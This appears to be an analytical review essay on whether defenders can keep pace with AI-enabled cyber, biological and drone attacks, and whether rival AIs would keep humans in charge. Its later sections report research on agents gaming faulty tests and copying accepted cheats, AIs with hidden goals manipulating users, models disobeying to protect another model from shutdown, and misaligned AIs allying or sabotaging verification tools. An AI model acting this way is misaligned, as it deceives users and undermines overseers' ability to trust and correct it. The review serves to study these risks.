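Critics think Project Glasswing has achieved less than Anthropic implied. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the lower figure to a narrower category in Anthropic's records and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. A broader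 count, 629, includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix.

The complaint about maintainers' workload is harder to answer. Some maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source projects, asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. False alarms also take time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. VulnCheck found that the project behind curl, a file-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low severity, and not yet assessed the other 9. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

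Flaws get fixed much faster when the organization that finds them also owns the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Checking each finding carefully before reporting it also seems to help. Cornelißen's small service does this, and developers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. Such a service could help other projects if someone paid for the checking.

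### Warnings and recorded attacks

Governments and companies expect much worse cyberattacks soon. Intelligence officials from allied countries wrote in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave organizations a similar deadline in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies expected hospitals and water treatment plants to face many more attacks as AI made advanced hacking cheaper. Some of the signatories sell AI or security services, but the intelligence officials had no such commercial interest.

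These are forecasts, and the available counts of attacks are much less dramatic. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the CVE catalog to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two of the flaws. Developers may have fixed the others in time, or the others may have been of little use to attackers. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers discovered themselves. AI agents have carried out real break-ins, such as the one at Hugging Face in July. But neither the warnings nor VulnCheck's count shows how fast attackers now turn a published flaw into an attack, which determines how many of the hospital's machines are exposed.

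### The cost of patching in a hurry

Organizations could install patches faster by testing them less, but a bad patch can shut down the system it is supposed to protect. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. If each patch had a 1 in 200 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 percent in a month with 20 patches and 39 percent in a month with 100.

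In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike reported that a bug in its checking software had let the update through, and it promised to release such updates in stages.

The update was meant to help the software recognize new attacks, not to repair a vulnerability, but a security patch sent to everyone at once carries the same risk. Releasing a patch in stages limits the damage if it is faulty, but leaves the last machines to receive it exposed for longer. That delay matters more when AI can build an exploit within days.

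### A weakness in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No ordinary patch can fix these weaknesses. The companies' joint statement named no algorithms (Anthropic, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Websites commonly use both to prove their identity and set up encrypted connections.

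When the mathematics is weak, every program that relies on it has to switch to another method. The US standards agency NIST had already published replacements, called post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses do not affect these standards.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems, which face a January 1 deadline, to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies endorsed the US government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but will finish in the first half of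 2027, with critical systems earlier.

British officials confirmed the discovery and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, saw no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. Defenders still have good reason to change their encryption quickly, because new encryption will not protect data that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

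Two companies made this discovery, but millions of organizations have to act on it. They can do so without learning what the weakness is. A new encryption method reveals little about what is wrong with the old one, whereas a software patch may point attackers to the flaw. When the fix reveals so little, the discoverers can keep a dangerous finding secret while everyone else builds the defense. But outsiders then cannot judge for themselves how serious the problem is or which systems to change first.

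The findings may not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could as well, and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help people develop such attacks, but other developers are not bound by those safeguards.

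Defenders also benefited from years of preparation for a different threat, quantum computers. Without it, cryptographers might have had to design and test a replacement while others searched for the same weakness. New methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, before it was in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at such attacks, since the world was already choosing new methods. His exception was if AI breaks all the mathematical problems those methods depend on. The possibility of further breaks is a reason to build systems that can change algorithms quickly, an ability Otto treats as the real measure of readiness.

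### The transition and the end state

Anthropic describes the present as a risky interim in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Like Buterin, it hopes defenders will then gain a permanent advantage. Both parts of this view could be right. Better tools and proofs support the hope for new software, while the backlog of unpatched flaws shows that existing software is still far from secure.

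At the average pace from May to November, developers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already on Anthropic's list, even if the company never reported another. AI could shorten that time by checking reports and writing patches. It would help much less with equipment that nobody can update. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining equipment each year, 73 percent will still be in use after three years.

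A company that writes its own software and controls its own servers could therefore reach the safer end state years before a small hospital does. If takeoff lasts only two or three years, the hospital will have vulnerable machines for most of that time. It can still reduce the danger through measures that don't depend on particular patches, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping detailed logs and separating old equipment from the rest of its network.

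## Whether defenders can keep pace against biological and other physical attacks

A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, but factories have to make every dose of a vaccine, and someone has to deliver and inject it. Health workers gave roughly 9 billion doses in the first year of vaccination against COVID-19, yet fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one by the end of that year. Someone also has to install air filters in each building and get protective masks to each person.

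A contagious pathogen spreads by copying itself, so the attacker's effort doesn't grow with the number of victims. Computer worms copy themselves too, but an owner can disconnect an infected computer, wipe it and restore it from a backup.

Biology also gives defenders some advantages. An attacker needs materials, equipment and weeks of careful work. A disease takes days to pass from one person to the next, while a computer worm can cross the world in minutes.

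### What it takes to stop an epidemic

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases will produce about 620 cases in the tenth round of infection if the reproduction number is 1.2, and about 35 if it is 0.9.

In his response to AI 2027, Buterin estimates that technologies already under development could cut the reproduction number of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. In his example, cleaner air reduces transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest strengthening of the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could then spread.

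Measles is a hard test. Its reproduction number in a population without immunity is often given as 12 to 18.

| Measles without defenses | After a 10-fold cut | After an 18-fold cut | After a 20-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The low end of Buterin's range would not stop measles, and his example would barely keep cases from rising if the disease's reproduction number starts at 18. His argument is stronger for less contagious diseases. The first strain of COVID-19 had a reproduction number of around 3, and a tenfold cut would have brought it to 0.3.

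The three factors multiply only if each measure works equally well on the infections that the others fail to prevent. This is doubtful, because people in quarantine usually stay at home with their families, where filters in offices and schools do nothing. The threefold cut from detection is also hard to achieve, because it requires preventing two thirds of all onward infections. If 80 percent of infected people found out in time and stayed at home, quarantine would have to prevent 83 percent of the infections they would otherwise have caused.

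Coverage matters even more. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor of k wherever it is in place, and it reaches a share c of all transmission, the share that remains is 1 − c + c/k. For example, air cleaning with a factor of 4 that reaches half of all transmission leaves 62.5 percent, so it cuts overall transmission by a factor of only 1.6. The next table applies the formula to Buterin's three measures, assuming that each has the same coverage and that gaps in one are unrelated to gaps in the others.

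| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined reduction | Measles, starting at 15 | A disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 13.9 times | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 11.0 times | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.21 | 1.04 |

Stopping a disease as contagious as measles would take almost complete coverage, while 80 percent would be more than enough for one like early COVID-19. Gaps in coverage would probably fall in the same places, since a town that cannot afford filters may not have daily tests either. A disease could keep spreading there even if the national average looked high enough to stop it.

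Buterin's factor of 4 for cleaner air is also hard to confirm. A 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber removed about 98 percent of airborne bacteria with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin. Results in ordinary buildings are less impressive. An Australian trial published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 tested an older type of ultraviolet lamp in the shared areas of aged-care homes. It found no significant reduction in its main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12 percent. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of partial coverage than about how well the light works.

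### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

How much defense people need depends partly on how many others can make a dangerous pathogen. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the manual and observational skills learned through practice, which good written answers may not supply.

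*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half of them could use the internet, and the others could also use the best models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

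So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. This is evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

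A reanalysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND makes the trial less comforting. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and chats. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that poor lab skills were the obstacle. But only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate for the lab work was as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent.

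The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 percent, because the people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. Still, bad advice from the models was part of the barrier, and developers have been fixing it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues more broadly that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

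AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

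Other trials are too small to settle much. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two earlier laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American developer Reflection, compares the company's new model with Kimi K3 in a planning exercise without laboratory work. It concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges that its sample was small and included a large outlier.

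### What developers have found

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, the company was unsure whether the model had reached the lower threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one.

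In tests, biology experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. They also found optimistic plans, guessed figures and errors of scale in its answers. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them forward. The errors therefore protect the public more from novices than from trained biologists. Anthropic had already said that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

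The newest results show steady improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams using Mythos 5.2 achieved in a 16-hour exercise what would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold but doubts that this testing would give advance warning of a sudden change.

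OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no sudden jump in ability, but an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. Outside testing caught the problem here, but it can't protect a model that users download and retrain.

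Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of its AI that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. In those cases, it banned the accounts of researchers whose work could have aided weapons development (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). Such work often also has legitimate uses, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

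The same abilities also help defenders. In another exercise with Mythos 5.1, biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from general biologists and which from plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. A small country could therefore get a good plan without hiring scarce specialists, but it would still have to carry out the plan.

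### Building the defenses in time

The cheapest defense is to stop an attacker from getting the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by checking it against the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. This screening fails if a single capable supplier skips it, whereas an air filter helps the people near it even if other buildings have none. In a test that researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for disguised pieces of a dangerous virus.

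AI makes screening harder too. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests, AI agents have evaded screening better than the median expert. In May 2025, the White House ordered new screening rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without them. In September 2026, Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), still pointed to gaps in screening and in federal rules for risky research.

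If an attack gets through, early warning helps. Standard tests look for known pathogens, but sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater can reveal a new one, even before anyone feels ill. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected gives 13 more days of warning than detecting it at one in 100. At an illustrative $10,000 a week per site, sequencing at 200 sites would cost about $104 million a year. Any large country could afford that, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the US wastewater program from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

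Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and an international effort aims to cut this to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle for one case to become more than 8 billion. If other defenses lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, cases would grow only 32-fold over the same period. Even a fast vaccine therefore depends on other measures to slow the spread until it is ready. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to redesign.

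Protective masks can work from the first day if people already have them. US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted reusable half-mask cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales by a factor of ten. At an illustrative $30 each, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. The masks would let these workers keep power stations, water plants and food deliveries running while everyone else stayed at home.

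Cleaning the air everywhere takes far longer. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, with 97 billion square feet of floor space. At an illustrative $2 per square foot, equipping them would cost around $194 billion. Crews would need 16 years at 1,000 buildings a day, and would have to equip about 5,400 a day to finish in three years. These figures exclude homes. Buterin expects AI and robots to speed up such work enormously, but a pathogen could arrive before they are available. Governments with only two or three years could start with masks, DNA screening and sequencing, and clean the air in hospitals, schools and public transport first.

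### Mirror life

These defenses work best against diseases that resemble known ones, but a disease caused by mirror bacteria would not resemble them. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. The amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium's molecules would all have the opposite handedness. Immune systems rely heavily on recognizing and breaking down molecules by their shape, so they might barely respond to it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognize it either.

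Nobody has made such an organism. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, judged that it was probably at least a decade away. They warned that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could persist in soil and water. Much of the arithmetic above would then no longer apply, because a reproduction number below 1 between people doesn't end an epidemic that keeps coming back from the environment. Air filters can protect people indoors, but not crops in open fields. Drugs might save some patients, but the scientists did not expect any countermeasure to protect whole ecosystems.

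They therefore proposed that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such attempts. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

Buterin says that his biological argument does not cover mirror life, although he doubts that mirror life could give an AI a sudden, clean victory. An organism that spread slowly could still be catastrophic if nobody could remove it. The scientists propose restraint rather than defense. For now, restraint needs no securing actor, because few laboratories have the skills and their funders can agree on a rule. But if AI brings the work within reach of thousands of groups, a voluntary rule will no longer be enough, and a distributed exit has no tested replacement for it.

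### Small drones

Drones are a simpler problem than pathogens because they don't reproduce. An attacker has to buy each one, so the contest is largely about costs. Chan warns in *AI risks from non-state actors* that better navigation may let small groups use cheap drones that find and strike targets on their own.

Shooting down drones with expensive missiles is a losing strategy, but cheaper defenses exist. Ukraine has used interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars against Russian attack drones that cost roughly ten times as much. It is harder to defend against an attacker who can choose the target. If someone can send 100 drones at $500 each, or $50,000 in all, against any one of 10,000 sites, giving every site 100 interceptors at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. Nets, walls and mobile defenses could reduce this cost. Buterin leaves mosquito-sized drones out of his biological argument,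 but he finds it easier to see how to defend against them than against many other weapons.

### One attack against many defenses

The drone example illustrates a general objection, which is that defenders have to prepare for every serious threat, while an attacker can concentrate on one they have neglected. If defenders needed a separate $5 billion program for each of 20 pathogens, they would spend $100 billion and still have nothing against a twenty-first. Masks and clean air work even against unpredicted airborne diseases, but not against threats that spread another way. Strong defenses elsewhere help only if the attack has to pass through them.

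Buterin concedes that an all-out biological war waged by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He again relies on deterrence, since an AI with much to lose may hold back if its attack is likely to fail even partly. The same reasoning could apply to governments. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis which finds that denying information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that a state program mostly has to be deterred.

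Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, which is difficult with biological attacks. Michael O'Hanlon, in a response to Chan, points out that biological laboratories are smaller and less distinctive than nuclear facilities, and that countries have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that expected to stay anonymous would have less reason to fear punishment if its attack failed.

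The appeal to deterrence does not cover attackers with little to lose. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's scoring, the chance of victory needed to justify an attack falls to zero for a terrorist who considers a failed attack no worse than doing nothing. An AI about to be shut down is in much the same position. Deterrence also does not prevent laboratory accidents, because they are not deliberate. In all these cases, people's safety depends on the masks, filters and screening already in place.

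## Whether rival AI systems would check one another and keep humans in charge

Masks and air filters protect people only if someone decides to pay for them and no attacker can disable all the defenses at once. Buterin sets three preconditions for such collective defenses. Physical security must be under local control, the strongest AI must be unable to hack all the defenses at once, and that AI must not control the supply of information.

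He thinks the first precondition could go either way. Some police forces answer to a strong national command and others to local governments, and AI may force countries to reorganize both. Governments could all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir, or they could combine locally developed and open-source technology. The supplier matters as much as the chain of command, because a thousand independent police forces that use the same company's AI could all lose it through a single flaw. Such a flaw would also break the second precondition, which otherwise depends on how well defenders secure their software.

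These preconditions limit what the strongest AI can do, but a distributed exit also requires that the other AIs not fail together, that they act against a dangerous system instead of joining it, and that they remain accountable to people.

### How much AI changes minds

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot, let people use it normally for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever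 the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

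The hidden attempt had little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject at all. Passing mentions also had little influence. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even for people who received the arguments. Users partly noticed the attempt, since they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

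This is reassuring about the risk of a company quietly editing a popular chatbot's instructions, but less reassuring about Buterin's third precondition. A minister who asks an AI whether the country needs its own defenses has started the kind of conversation in which AI persuades best. A developer could also train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. AI's influence also extends beyond opinions, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior.

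### An AI on the user's side

To counter persuasion, Buterin wants a more varied information ecosystem, so that no single platform reaches everyone, and he wants people to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans on the user's phone for threats such as false rumors. Getting everyone to adopt such tools would take too long if superintelligence arrived within a few years, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, civil servants and key people in companies.

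*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI could protect people from manipulation by another. In the experiment, 120 participants made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI. When the AI had a hidden goal, participants made the decision it was steering them toward 65.4 percent of the time. For some participants, a second AI, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings of possible manipulation. The warden could not block anything, but it cut the manipulator's success rate to 30.4 percent.

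The warden was an older, weaker model than the manipulator, which supports Buterin's hope that a slightly less intelligent ally is enough. In simulations where AIs replaced the human users, manipulators succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The main drawback was false alarms. When the AI adviser was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision, partly because the warden sometimes mistook ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for manipulation.

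A success rate of 30 percent is still high for important decisions. If an official made ten such decisions, each with an independent manipulation attempt, the chance of at least one attempt succeeding would be 97 percent. The manipulators were also told only to steer the user, whereas a superintelligence might try to defeat the warden as well.

Kokotajlo doubts that a loyal AI would exist in time. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027 and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who would build and deploy the protective tools before the leading company's AI could obstruct them. The warden experiment weakens this objection for today's systems, because Wachowiak and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model. But it cannot show that developers will be able to make a much stronger model loyal.

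### Shared faults

A loyal adviser is of little use if it has the same blind spots as the AI it watches. Demski, who doubts that companies would fail independently, notes that data from one AI can make another behave like it. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10 percent chance of missing an attack. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they all share a flaw that hides the attack, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 percent, and adding an eleventh AI with the same flaw would not help.

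Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on the leading developers to catch one another's failures. When one model graded the others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

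Asking several models at once may not solve the problem. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), panels of three models answered medical questions but were not reliably safer than their best member. On average, all three models gave the same wrong answer about 6 percent of the time, and a panel of highly capable open models did so 9 percent of the time when given reference documents.

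Some models do err independently, however. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight of ten models tended to go wrong on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how alike models are can change drastically with the set of models and questions, and with how much agreement one would expect from independent models. All these experiments measured mistakes rather than goals, and two AIs could make the same errors in medicine but have different goals.

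### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid's evidence that bad habits pass between agents comes from 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

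When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record showed that the system had accepted it. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

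Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three more rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent in networks where they posted warnings.

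A company that uses copies of one model to check one another's work may therefore get much less protection than one would expect from the number of copies. The experiments are weaker evidence about rivals, because 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model and the agents were teammates with no reason to expose one another. A competitor's AI might never see the shared record, and its owner could gain by reporting the cheating.

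Training also made a difference, as it did in Gray Swan's comparison of developers. The accepted cheat spread among all the OpenAI models Vaid tested and two small open-weight models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid did not mix agents from competing companies in one team, so it is unclear whether Claude's reports would have stopped the others or whether Claude would have kept resisting as the number of cheats grew.

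### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

In the comments on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to ally against humanity and suggests that they would divide the gains. Such an alliance would be deliberate, unlike copying a teammate's shortcut. Demski warns that the coalition could fail to produce the defenses people needed, or produce poor versions.

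Another commenter, GideonF, replied that one of the AIs might gain more by siding with people. With three misaligned AIs, each might get a third of the spoils. People could instead offer one of them, say, 80 percent of all future resources to defeat the other two. If the joint takeover has a probability P of success and the alliance with people has a probability Q, the AI does better with people when

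0.8 × Q > P/3, or Q > 0.42 × P.

Even if the joint takeover were certain to succeed, the AI would need only a 42 percent chance of beating the other two with human help for defecting to be the better choice. With ten misaligned AIs, each would get a tenth and the required chance would fall to 12.5 percent, but the defector would face nine opponents.

Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its promises, it could sabotage the tools, perhaps by exploiting errors in software that checks mathematical proofs. If Ruthenis is right, the AI has even more reason to betray its partners, because by cheating people too it can hope to get everything, but people lose most of the benefit of the deal. Finnveden also thought it unlikely that humanity would credibly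 offer the AI so much.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to small states, which can hope that others will punish whoever breaks a treaty with them. Humans would need at least one capable AI to punish anyone who betrayed them, either because that AI was aligned or because it would lose from the betrayal.

Misaligned AIs would also have trouble trusting one another, since each might turn on its partners once people were out of the way. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs solve this by jointly designing a successor that enforces their agreement. Finnveden's prediction is more likely to come true if AIs can inspect one another's code and goals much better than people can. If they cannot, their mutual suspicion gives people some room to bargain.

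Evidence from current models is mixed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that this might come from a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity. But models also work against closely related models when instructed to. In the warden experiment with human users, both the manipulator and the warden were versions of Google's Gemini.

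### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI attacked or conspired against them. In gradual disempowerment, competition moves work and decisions to AI until people have little influence left. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some power over both. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how such scenarios extend to culture, where AI-generated content shapes what people want, and to politics, where an efficient state run by AI no longer depends on democratic participation.

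Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows 10 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge of major decisions and grows 5 percent. After 20 years, the second company has 28 percent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 9 percent. This can happen without anyone wanting it, since each manager who gives up a slow human review may just be trying to keep up. People could also keep their formal authority long after losing real power, much as Britain collects taxes in the king's name although the king does not decide how to spend them.

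Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that handing decisions to an aligned AI could give people more effective control, because it could handle complex problems better than they do. A company could let AI run its business as fast as any rival's, on the condition that people still received the profits and could change the AI's goals. If this condition slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the company in the example would still have 49 percent of the business after 50 years. Competition pushes companies to delegate decisions, but not obviously to give away the profits. Davidson also points out that a gradual loss of influence leaves people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help.

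This reply is strong if developers need to delay only once to align their AI and can then keep the benefit. If every new generation of AI needs another delay to keep it answering to people, the losses compound, and the outcome looks more like the first example. Even if the reply holds, owners are better protected than everyone else. If a few shareholders and officials control the AI, humans remain in control, but most people would depend on the generosity of those few or on tax revenue, which the state might be able to spend as it likes without public support.

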